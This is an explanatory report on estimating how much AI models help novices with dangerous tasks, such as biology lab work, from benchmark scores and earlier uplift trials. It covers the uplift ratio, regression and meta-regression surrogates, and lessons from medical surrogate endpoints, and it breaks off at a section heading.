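# Forecasting the Human Uplift of New AI Models from Benchmark Scores and Earlier Uplift Trials

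## What uplift is, and why it cannot be measured for every new model

In AI safety, uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with only ordinary tools such as web search. Researchers use the word mostly for dangerous tasks, such as making a virus with no training in biology. Testing people on such a task would be unethical, so researchers give volunteers a safe task that needs similar skills and compare those who have the model with those who do not.

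*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small and harmless trial. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. The job took about three days. They had to get a loop of DNA into the bacteria, pick out and grow cells that had taken it up, switch on production of the protein and hand in a sample for chemical analysis. Five of them, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's model o1 and the internet, while the other five could use only the internet.

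An experiment like this, which compares people with and without access to a model, is called an uplift trial. The five people without the model are the control group. Control participants usually have internet access because someone planning real harm would have it too, and taking it away would make the model look more useful than it is. However, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, cautions that search engines increasingly build AI into their results, so a control group may get some of the AI help it is supposed to go without.

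A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models without human participants. A benchmark for the Los Alamos job might contain a few hundred questions like "The plates show no colonies the next morning. Which of these mistakes would explain it?" Once someone has written the questions, researchers can give them to each new model as it comes out.

The model-alone score is the score an AI gets on the trial's task with no human involved. If the volunteers had to diagnose the empty plates in writing, a researcher could give o1 the same assignment and grade its answer by the same rules. o1 has no model-alone score for the lab work itself, because a chatbot cannot pick a colony off a plate.

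### The uplift ratio

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a single number for the result of a trial, the uplift ratio:

U = (average performance with the model) / (average performance without it)

A value of 1 means no gain, and a value below 1 means people did worse with the model than without it. At Los Alamos, three of the five people with o1 finished the whole job on their first attempt, compared with one of the five in the control group, so U = 0.6 / 0.2 = 3.

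That 3 is worth very little as a measurement, and Romero-Severson and colleagues do not claim statistical significance for it. If one more control participant had succeeded, U would have been 1.5. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. After a second attempt the published totals are four of five against three of five, which brings the ratio down to 1.3. (The description of those second attempts mentions only one further success in the control group. That would make two of five, and a ratio of 2.)

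If the one successful control participant had failed, the denominator would have been zero and U infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning, since it suggests that the model lets people do something they could not do before. In a small trial, an infinite ratio may also arise by chance. If one novice in five can do the task unaided, all five members of a control group will fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about one time in three.

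The ratio has no units, so it is easy to compare across tasks that researchers score in different ways. But it leaves out the absolute level, so anyone using U also needs the two success rates. A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 30% to 90% both give U = 3, yet they would worry a biosecurity official to very different degrees.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every study measure people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Without the model-alone score, a researcher cannot tell whether participants worked with the model or just passed on its answer. In a hypothetical written task, novices solve 20% unaided and 60% with the model, while the model alone solves 80%. U is 3, but the novices would have done better by copying the model's answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, where models working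 alone often beat novices who were using them. Uplift therefore depends on both what the model can do and how much of that a user can get out of it.

### Work at a computer and work at the bench

Many uplift trials involve no laboratory work. Participants write a plan, answer questions about a protocol or produce some code, and graders score the text. Zhang and colleagues ran such a study with eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Other trials, like the one at Los Alamos, have participants use real equipment and check what they made.

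The two kinds of task can give very different results. Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues were about four times as accurate with AI models as without them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave largely the same models to novices in a physical laboratory and found no significant difference in how many completed the main sequence of tasks. The studies measured different outcomes, so the comparison is imperfect, but the gap is large enough that an uplift figure means little unless the reader knows which kind of task produced it.

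Hong and colleagues offer some reasons why a model's good answers may not lead to good laboratory work. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when a reply is wrong. Some laboratory skills are also tacit, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging their health by eye. The Los Alamos team also found a more basic problem while designing their pilot: an earlier version of the chatbot, which could handle video and audio, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

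### Why release decisions depend on uplift

AI developers publish safety policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that require further action, such as stronger safeguards. Several of these thresholds concern how much a model helps people. In the versions that Vaccaro and colleagues quote, OpenAI commits to tracking whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, and Anthropic to tracking whether its models "significantly help" individuals to deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do without the model, so counterfactual assistance is uplift. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials were one factor in its decision to apply a stricter safety level to Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

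For some years developers could often manage without trials, because a score below that of human experts on a biology benchmark helped to rule out the worst risks. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, points out that this argument no longer works. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and models now beat experts on most such benchmarks. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous in a novice's hands, but it cannot rule that out either, so someone has to find out what people can do with the model.

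### A trial takes months and models arrive every few weeks

The study by Hong and colleagues is the best public record of what measuring uplift involves. The team designed and piloted laboratory tasks, obtained approval from an ethics board, and recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience. Participants received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI models, then attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those of the two groups so that graders could not tell who had used AI. The paper came out on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session.

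METR reports that the trial took four people over a year and cost $1.9 million. A second one should go faster, now that a team has learned how to do it. But according to METR, the time between the end of a model's training and the planning of its release is days or a few weeks, and the laboratory sessions alone would take longer than that.

A smaller trial would be quicker, but it would often be inconclusive. A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos was too small to show whether o1 helped, and its organisers say even studies of that kind can take months to plan and run. In Boston, even 153 participants were too few for the trial's main outcome. So few people in either group completed the core tasks that the researchers later calculated the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

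Money is less of an obstacle than one might expect. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* gives low cost and repeatability as advantages of automated tests over laboratory trials. METR's figures complicate the first half of that. It puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test, a leading benchmark, at an estimated $0.4 million and that of another, LAB-Bench, at $2.9 million, which is more than the trial. The saving comes afterwards, when a new model appears and the same questions are ready to use. (It does not last for ever, since models now outgrow most benchmarks within months.)

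A trial is harder to rerun on a new model than a benchmark is. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies, with a median of 110 participants per study. One interviewee said reviewers had asked why the team had not tried some other model, and answered, "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run." The team would have to recruit new participants, because the old ones have already done the task.

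Models also change while a trial is under way, and the trial then measures a mixture of models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both came out during the eight weeks in Boston, and the organisers made them available to participants. Zhang and colleagues had to do the same with Claude Opus 4 halfway through their data collection. Sometimes the change is unannounced. A researcher working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests under the same name, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

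Anthropic dates its launches publicly, which makes the pace easy to check. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) contain eleven launch dates between early February and early October:

| Launch in 2026 | Claude model | Days since previous launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | – |
| 17 February | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | 58 |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | 42 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | 12 |
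| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | 21 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 24 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 39 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | 21 |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | 6 |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | 9 |

The average gap is a little over 24 days. Anthropic went at least eight weeks without a launch, the time that the Boston participants spent in the laboratory, only once, between February and April. The launches in the table all fall within a shorter period than the year that the trial took to set up and run, and the table covers only one developer. According to the same notes, Anthropic removed Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from the list of models that users of its app can choose on 16 January 2026. Participants in Boston had used models from that series, and the trial's results came out a month after the removal.

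Some models in the table would not need their own trial. Haiku 5.5 is small and cheap, and several others look like minor versions, which are incremental updates within a model generation. A new generation involves new training at scale or a new method. But a version number is a weak guide to how much uplift has changed, and a developer releasing a model in two weeks still needs some estimate of it.

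METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmark tests that developers can run on every model in between. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical model that would estimate a new version's U from its benchmark scores and the results of earlier trials. Both proposals rely on benchmark scores for models that no volunteer has tried. The question is whether those scores and the earlier trials can replace a new trial, and how far off the estimate might be.

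## The proposed regression model and how it would be trained

Vaccaro and colleagues, a group at MIT, propose estimating uplift with a weighted sum of benchmark scores:

U ~ β₁·BM₁ + β₂·BM₂ + … + βₙ·BMₙ

U is the uplift ratio on one kind of task, and BM₁ to BMₙ are an AI model's scores on n benchmarks. Each coefficient β is the weight on one benchmark, and the tilde means "is modelled as". A builder uses the results of past trials to find the coefficients that bring the weighted sum of scores as close as possible to the uplift measured in those trials. The fitted equation is called a regression surrogate because it stands in for a new trial.

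Each row of training data covers one model in one trial, and holds the U from that trial and the model's score on each benchmark. As an invented example, suppose the fitted coefficients are 0.03 for a biology exam and 0.01 for a test of instruction-following, both marked out of 100. For a model that scores 60 and 50, the estimated U is 0.03 × 60 + 0.01 × 50 = 2.3. If the next version scores 70 and 55, the estimate rises to 2.65. The coefficient of 0.03 means that if two models differ by one point on the biology exam and tie on the other test, their U differs by 0.03 on average. Training a model on more biology wouldn't necessarily raise its U by that much, because models that do well on biology exams usually differ from weaker ones in many other ways.

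Some trials don't fit into a single row of the training data because participants could use several models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants could switch between o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, several Claude models and others, and only 11% of them used Claude Opus 4. Whoever builds the regression would have to choose which benchmark scores to enter for that trial, such as those of the best available model or an average weighted by use.

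### What the proposal includes and what it leaves open

The surrogate is meant for minor versions. A developer would enter the new version's benchmark scores into the equation and run human trials only as spot checks or when the forecast passes a preset threshold.

Vaccaro and colleagues expect the right benchmarks to depend on the type of risk. For biological risk, they suggest combining instruction-following tests with graduate-level biology exams. For cyberattacks, they suggest combining general coding tests, such as the short programming problems in HumanEval, with tests of writing exploits or breaking into systems.

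A later trial supports using a separate equation for each danger. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 527 people with little relevant training wrote attack plans for fictional scenarios, some with a single pre-release model and some with only a search engine. Experts rated the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model produced what the study counts as material uplift for radiological weapons, but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. A model has only one score on a general benchmark, so an equation built on general benchmarks alone would give the same forecast for all four. However, separate equations would each be fitted to fewer trials.

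Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that their method would reward people for creating benchmarks that predict uplift. That seems right in principle, but it takes many trials to tell a predictive benchmark from one that correlates with uplift by chance. If we compared 20 benchmarks, unrelated to uplift and to each other, with the results of five trials, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one would show a correlation of 0.88 or stronger, positive or negative.

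The researchers proposing the regression would eventually prefer causal theories of uplift to correlations. Such a theory would explain whether a model helps by supplying information that people lack, by speeding up work they could do anyway, or by suggesting approaches they would not have thought of. It would also describe how people use the model, for instance as an oracle or as a collaborator. These details affect which benchmarks belong in the equation. Zhang and colleagues found a hint of how models help. Access to models raised the share of responses in which someone had corrected a major error by 37 percentage points (with a wide interval, from 6 to 67), while the rate of independent research did not change significantly. If catching errors is what helps novices, a troubleshooting benchmark should predict uplift better than a test of facts.

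The proposal is about a page long and is described as an initial step. It does not fit the equation to any data, choose a fitting method or specify how many trials would be needed. As of autumn 2026, nobody appears to have published a fitted version for dangerous tasks. The closest studies predict other outcomes and do not use benchmark scores. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) relates the persuasiveness of 17 models to the computing power used to train them. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) does much the same for the speed of over 500 professionals who used one of 13 models.

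The printed equation also lacks an intercept, the constant that a regression normally adds to the weighted sum. If an AI model scores zero on every benchmark, people using it should do about as well as the control group, so U should be near 1. The equation instead gives U = 0, which would mean that they achieve nothing. The omission may just be shorthand, but anyone building the regression has to include an intercept. The equation also has no error term, so it gives a forecast of 2.65 without showing whether a result of 1.5 or 4 would be surprising.

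### Choosing what to predict

If a task has a maximum score, U has a maximum too. The group with the model can't score above 100%, so if the control group's average score is H, U can't exceed 1/H. For example, a control average of 25% limits U to 4.

One of the task sets that Zhang and colleagues used shows how tight this limit can get. On a set of long virology problems the control group scored 58%, probably because the organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper. No model could have pushed U above 1.72 there. (The group with models in fact scored slightly lower, at 53%.)

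Vaccaro and colleagues recommend making trials large enough to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as U ≥ 5. The ceiling can make this impossible. If the control group scores above 20%, U cannot reach 5 in a trial of any size, although a linear equation could still forecast that value.

Whoever builds the regression can avoid some of these problems by having it predict a different number. The table compares four options using invented success rates. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the odds ratio is the odds with the AI model divided by the odds without it.

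| Control group | With the model | U | Log of U | Difference | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 | 1.39 | 15 points | 4.75 |
| 25% | 70% | 2.8 | 1.03 | 45 points | 7.0 |
| 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 0.41 | 30 points | 6.0 |

The first row ranks highest on U but lowest on both the difference and the odds ratio. The choice of scale therefore affects which past models count as most helpful, and so which benchmarks seem to predict uplift.

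The logarithm of U makes doubling and halving equal steps in opposite directions (0.69 and −0.69), and a forecast on this scale never converts back to a negative U. However, log U still has a ceiling, as does the difference in scores, which cannot exceed 100% minus H. Unlike log U, the difference can be used when the control group scores zero, but 15 points on an exam may not be comparable to 15 points on a grader's rubric.

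The odds ratio has no ceiling, which makes it the best choice for tasks that people either complete or fail. Its weakness is that few readers can picture it. To turn it back into U, one needs the control group's success rate:

U = OR / (1 − H + H × OR)

An odds ratio of 7 corresponds to a U of 6.6 if 1% of people succeed unaided, 2.8 if 25% do and 1.5 if 60% do. Anyone making a forecast for a new model therefore has to state which control group they are assuming.

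The scale of a published result is not always obvious. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but the confidence interval they give for that figure is for an odds ratio. The accuracies they report, about 5% and just over 17%, imply a U of roughly 3.4. Entering 4.16 as a U value in the training data would therefore probably mix two scales.

If nobody in the control group succeeds, U, its logarithm and the odds ratio are all infinite. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each group. If three of five people succeed with the model and none of five without it, this gives a U of 7. Adding a tenth instead of a half gives 31, so the result depends largely on the amount added. A better method is to fit the numbers of successes and failures directly with logistic regression, which predicts odds and can use a group with no successes without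 adjustment.

### Too few trials for so many benchmarks

With ten benchmarks and five trials, a builder has five equations and ten unknown coefficients. Infinitely many sets of coefficients will match all five trials perfectly, and they will disagree about the next model. The same thing happens on a smaller scale with two trials and three benchmarks (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Biology | Instruction-following | Coding | U |
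| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30 | 50 | 10 | 1.5 |
| B | 50 | 75 | 20 | 2.5 |
| C (new) | 60 | 80 | 60 | ? |

A coefficient of 0.05 on biology and zero on the rest fits A and B exactly and predicts 3.0 for model C. Coefficients of 0.02 on instruction-following and 0.05 on coding also fit A and B exactly, but predict 4.6. The two trials give no reason to prefer either set of coefficients.

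Ridge regression is a standard way to choose. It looks for the coefficients that make this total as small as possible:

Σ (actual U − fitted U)² + λ × (β₁² + β₂² + … + βₙ²)

The first part is the usual measure of misfit, summed over the trials. The second part penalizes large coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a very small λ, the coefficients in the example are about 0.027, 0.009 and 0.023, and the forecast for C is 3.7. Ridge spreads the weight over all three benchmarks because the penalty is smaller for several small coefficients than for one large one. The trials still provide no reason to prefer 3.7 to 3.0 or 4.6.

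A larger λ shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Builders normally put all benchmarks on a common scale first and leave the intercept out of the penalty, so shrinking the coefficients moves every forecast towards the average U of past trials. This makes forecasts less erratic, but it is also likely to understate the uplift from a model that outscores all its predecessors, which is the case a safety team worries about most.

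More trials would be of limited help because benchmark scores are strongly correlated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared the scores of 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) on the same twelve benchmarks. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and a single weighted combination of the twelve accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. If models that do well in biology nearly always do well in coding too, even 30 trials might not show which of the two matters for uplift.

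The simplest answer is to use a capability index, one number per model that summarises its scores on many benchmarks:

U = a + b × index

This leaves two coefficients, few enough to try estimating from five trials. However, the index hides differences between models with similar overall scores. Zhu tried to predict each benchmark from the other eleven, and found that three summary numbers did better than one with linear methods, while one did better with methods based on decision trees. The gain from using three numbers was modest and took 96 configurations to find, and nobody has a comparable number of uplift trials.

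A capability index can miss differences between individual models. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 between models' scores as teammates and a public capability index, among the ten models whose settings match. Yet Gemini 4 Argon scored 11 points higher as a teammate than Claude Fable 5.1, although the two are within one point of each other on the index. If uplift behaves similarly, an index would predict the general trend but still be well off for individual models. An index is still the better choice for a first surrogate, because a builder with five trials can't estimate anything finer.

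### Large trials, small trials and different kinds of trial

Ordinary regression gives every trial the same weight, which makes little sense when one trial had ten participants and another had hundreds. For the U of 3 from Los Alamos, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 20. In an invented trial with 100 people in each group, where 60 succeed with the model and 20 without it, U is also 3, but the interval is about 2.0 to 4.6.

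Meta-regression is regression in which each data point is a whole study and more precise studies count for more. For the logarithm of U it looks like this:

log Uᵢ = a + b × indexᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

The subscript i labels the trial. The term eᵢ is the error from chance variation in who took part, and its variance vᵢ can be calculated from the trial's size and results. The term uᵢ covers real differences between trials that the index does not explain, such as a harder task or more skilled participants. Its variance, usually written τ², must be estimated from how far the trials scatter around the line. Each trial then gets a weight of 1/(vᵢ + τ²).

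In the example, vᵢ is 0.93 for Los Alamos and 0.047 for the large trial. If τ² were zero, the large trial would count 20 times as much as Los Alamos. With an invented τ² of 0.25, it would count only about four times as much. The large trial's result is precise, but only for one task and one group of people.

The between-trial variance also limits how good a forecast can be. Even if a builder knew a and b perfectly and forecast a U of 3, with τ² at 0.25 the true uplift in a new trial would fall between about 1.1 and 8 in 95% of cases. The prediction interval for the trial's measured result would be wider still, because participants vary by chance.

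A builder can try to reduce τ² by adding features of the trials to the equation, such as whether the work took place on paper or in a laboratory. Education research has been doing this for longer. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a review of studies of AI in mathematics teaching, finds larger effects in studies where students used the AI for longer. The review was also meant to test whether earlier experience with AI mattered, but none of the studies had measured it. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) finds that in programming courses, it mattered a great deal whether students kept the AI during the final test. Uplift trials differ in just as many ways, but each feature a builder adds means another coefficient to estimate.

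The participants may matter more than any of this. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) makes that claim in its title, based on 14 three-person teams that each used one of four models to forecast events. Four models are too few to rule out an effect of benchmark scores.

One way to cancel out differences between trials is to compare models only with other models in the same trial. Hackenburg and colleagues did this by giving each of their three studies its own intercept, so that a study with easily persuaded participants could not make its models look better. This worked because each study tested several models. If a trial has only one model, its own intercept will fit it perfectly, and the trial adds nothing to the estimate of b. A trial with five models is therefore more useful to a builder than its single set of participants might suggest.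 Its five results are not fully independent if they share a control group, because a control group that does poorly by chance raises all five ratios at once, and the fitting method has to allow for that.

Weighting deals with noise in the trials but not with noise in the benchmark scores, which come from a limited number of questions. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) illustrates the effect of noise on a different problem, predicting how changes to an AI product will affect its customers. In the example, an offline test that explains 60% of the real variation in customer outcomes appears to explain only 24% when both are measured with noise. Schultzberg proposes subtracting the known noise variances before computing the relationship. His example has 200 past experiments. With five or ten uplift trials, the corrected figure would be very uncertain, so a weak correlation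 would be hard to interpret either way.

### When the relationship is not a straight line

Uplift may not rise by the same amount with every extra point on a benchmark, so a linear equation may fit poorly. A model that is often wrong may be no use to novices who can't spot its mistakes, so uplift might stay flat until the model is fairly reliable and then climb. It might later level off because participants are limited by their manual skill or the time allowed.

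For tasks that people complete or fail, predicting the odds takes care of the ceiling. The equation becomes:

log-odds with the model = log-odds without it + a + b × index

Any value on the right side of the equation converts to a success rate between 0% and 100%. For example, if a is −1 and b is 0.05 (both invented values) and 25% of the control group succeeds, models that score 40, 60, 80 and 100 on the index have a U of 1.9, 2.8, 3.5 and 3.8. The gains shrink as U approaches its limit of 4.

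The benchmark scores may need a similar adjustment. Going from 90% to 95% halves a model's errors, while going from 40% to 45% cuts them by only about 8%. If a builder uses the log-odds of the score instead of the raw score, the first gain counts more than three times as much as the second. This helps when a benchmark is near saturation, where the best models score so high that it no longer separates them, but a few badly written questions can then have a large effect on the transformed score.

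Hackenburg and colleagues fitted both a straight line and a more flexible, free-form curve to persuasiveness against the logarithm of computing power, then compared how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. The curve was not significantly better, so they kept the line, with a slope of 1.6 percentage points of opinion change for each tenfold increase in computing power. This comparison is weak evidence that the true relationship is straight, because it is hard to show that a flexible curve predicts better with only 17 models. Five uplift trials are probably too few to fit a free-form curve at all.

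Their results also show that the choice of predictor can matter more than the shape of the line. Among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, they found no reliable slope. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. Benchmarks test the finished model, so they might pick up differences that computing power doesn't reflect.

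### Adding the AI's own score on the task

The model-alone score is in effect a benchmark made from the trial's own task, so it is an obvious candidate to add to the equation as a term c × A, where A is the score. Getting it for each new model takes far less time than recruiting participants.

However, the share of a model's ability that reaches its users varies a lot. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models scored 25% on one set of molecular biology questions, while models alone scored 49%. On LAB-Bench, the novices scored 42% and models alone scored 61%. On a test about human pathogens, the novices matched the average model at 41%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, they scored 28%, higher than the best model alone at 21%. A few participants had found some of those questions posted online, which may account for part of that result.

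An experiment with simpler tasks suggests that the regression is missing a measure of how well people judge when to trust the AI. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) predicts how accurately a person and an AI will label images together. Its model accounts for how well each one's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and on one set of images its predictions were off by only 2.1 percentage points on average. A version that used accuracy alone fitted worst of the four compared in the study. Labelling an image is much simpler than planning an experiment, but novices using a chatbot also have to judge when to believe it. Uplift trials could record how often participants accept wrong answers and reject right ones, and anyone building the regression could then test whether those rates improve its forecasts.

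Laboratory work has no model-alone score. The model's score on a written version of the same job could be used instead, but with caution, because written and laboratory results differ. For written tasks, the model-alone score is probably worth including. It is likely to rise with general capability, and a handful of trials is too few to separate the two effects, so it may be better to use the score in place of the capability index than alongside it.

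## How to test whether a surrogate can be trusted

A regression can match every past trial and still be wrong about the next model. Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. It can take years to find out whether a cancer drug helps people live longer, so many trials instead measure how soon the disease gets worse. Statisticians call this kind of quick substitute for a slow outcome a surrogate endpoint. Benchmark scores serve the same purpose when they stand in for an uplift trial, and they can fail in the same ways.

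### The heart drugs that raised deaths

People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so giving them drugs that suppress those beats seemed sensible in the 1980s. The US Food and Drug Administration approved two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, because of their effect on heart rhythm, although nobody had shown that they saved lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats also prevent deaths. It enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned each patient to a drug or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Irregular heart rhythms caused 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group,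 and these were the deaths the drugs were supposed to prevent.

Irregular heartbeats correlated with death, but suppressing them with these drugs made death more likely. Buyse's *Validation of surrogate endpoints using meta-analyses of individual patient data* repeats Fleming and DeMets's warning that "a correlate does not make a surrogate".

The AI equivalent might be a new version that scores no higher on biology exams but is much better at detecting a novice's mistakes. A regression built on exam scores would forecast no rise in uplift, and a developer who relied on it would release a more dangerous model without further checks.

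### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A measurement deserves the name "surrogate" only if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid way to test whether the treatment affects the true outcome. Statisticians usually break this down into four conditions:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
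2. The treatment changes the true outcome.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are associated.
4. Once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient had tells us nothing more about the true outcome.

Condition 4, the hardest to meet, requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. The heart drugs could not have met it, because they must have harmed patients in a way that the count of irregular beats did not reflect. For AI, it would require any two models with the same benchmark scores to give people the same uplift. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 have similar index scores but differ in teamwork, which suggests that a single index will not meet this condition.

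The criteria are hard to apply even in medicine. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) applied them to two large trials that added a third drug to a standard treatment for ovarian cancer. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the true outcome was survival. Condition 2 failed because the effect on survival was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Researchers most want a surrogate when the effect on survival is still unclear, which is when this condition tends to fail.

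A test of condition 4 may find no remaining effect of treatment simply because it had too few patients. Some statisticians therefore calculate the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. In the ovarian cancer trials this came to 134%, which makes little sense as a proportion. A current reporting standard, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice.

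### Association across patients and across trials

Most researchers now ask for two kinds of association. Patients who do better on the surrogate should also do better on the true outcome. Across trials, treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate should also have a larger effect on the true outcome.

A surrogate can predict individual patients' outcomes without predicting a treatment's effect on those outcomes. *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) describes a set of trials in which patients whose tumours shrank lived significantly longer, but a treatment's effect on shrinkage was a very poor guide to its effect on survival. One possible reason is that healthier patients are more likely both to respond to a drug and to live longer. So although tumour shrinkage can help a doctor judge how a patient is likely to fare, a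 regulator can't use it to judge whether a new drug extends life.

Someone choosing between treatments needs the association across trials. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* notes that agencies deciding which treatments to pay for consider it the most important kind of evidence. To measure it, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues estimate two numbers for each trial: the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true outcome. In its simpler version, their trial-level R² is the squared correlation between the two:

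R² = (covariance of the two effects)² / (variance of the effect on the surrogate × variance of the effect on the true outcome)

An R² of 1 means the effect on the surrogate exactly determines the effect on the true outcome, while an R² of 0 means it is no help in predicting it. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, a study of lung cancer, uses a scale on which values above 0.9 are excellent and values of 0.25 or lower are poor.

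Buyse and colleagues found a trial-level R² of about 0.94 for ovarian cancer. They also looked at a trial for an eye disease, using patients' change in vision after six months as a surrogate for their change after a year. Although the surrogate was the same measurement taken six months earlier, R² was only 0.69 across hospitals and 0.48 across patients, and they judged both too low to rely on.

### How large a change in the surrogate is enough

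A decision-maker can't tell from R² what to do with a particular result. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a more practical number, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real effect on the true outcome. To find it, a statistician draws the regression line through past trials, with 95% prediction limits on either side, and looks for the point where the whole interval lies on the beneficial side of "no effect".

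In ten trials of early colorectal cancer with 10,255 patients, this threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.93 for the cancer returning or the patient dying. A hazard ratio is the risk at any given time with the new treatment divided by the risk with the old one. A new treatment that cuts that risk by at least 7% should therefore extend survival. The calculation assumes researchers know the effect on the surrogate exactly. In a real trial, they would need the whole confidence interval for that effect to be below 0.93.

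A safety team can use the same method, but it usually wants to show that uplift is low. With a between-trial variance of 0.25, as in the earlier example, the true uplift in a new trial will usually be within a factor of 2.7 of the forecast. A forecast therefore rules out U = 5 only if it is below about 1.9, and rules out no gain (U = 1) only if it is above 2.7. A forecast of 2.3 rules out neither, so the team would learn very little from it.

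The useful threshold for a developer is thus the highest benchmark score at which the entire prediction interval stays below the level of concern. If a new version scores higher, the developer needs other evidence.

### A thousand participants can still be one data point

In a cancer trial, each patient has their own surrogate result, but in an uplift trial of one AI model, everyone given the model shares the same benchmark scores. The trial therefore gives one set of scores and one U. A thousand participants would make that U very precise, but it would still be a single data point, which can't determine the slope of a line relating U to benchmark scores.

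The ovarian cancer researchers faced a milder version of this problem. They had 1,194 patients but only four trials, which was too few, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate unit. This gave them 50 units, and it worked because the treatment's effect on the surrogate differed between hospitals. Splitting the volunteers in an uplift trial by city or week would not help, because every subgroup would have the same benchmark scores, so adding data points requires testing more models.

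If participants who got more accurate answers from the model did better on the task, that would not show that a more accurate model gives people more uplift. Those participants may have asked better questions because they already knew more, and they might have done well without the model too. Similarly, longer survival among patients whose tumours shrank did not show that drugs that shrink tumours extend life.

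Medical examples also show that a correlation estimated from a few trials can be very uncertain. *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between effects on PFS2 and effects on OS across 15 breast cancer trials, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.89. With only five trials, the interval for the same correlation would be roughly −0.5 to 0.98, using a standard approximation. A builder with five uplift trials could therefore find a correlation of 0.71 and still not know whether higher benchmark scores go with more uplift or less.

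A single unusual trial can also dominate the result. In advanced colorectal cancer, Buyse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between effects on disease progression and on survival, across ten trials with 3,089 patients. Without one trial of 150 patients, in which the treatment had worked extremely well, the correlation was 0.74. They found no fault in that trial that would justify leaving it out. They advise testing a surrogate on several treatments of varying effectiveness. For uplift, this means having trials of both weak and strong models, and of models from different developers.

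### Testing forecasts in time order

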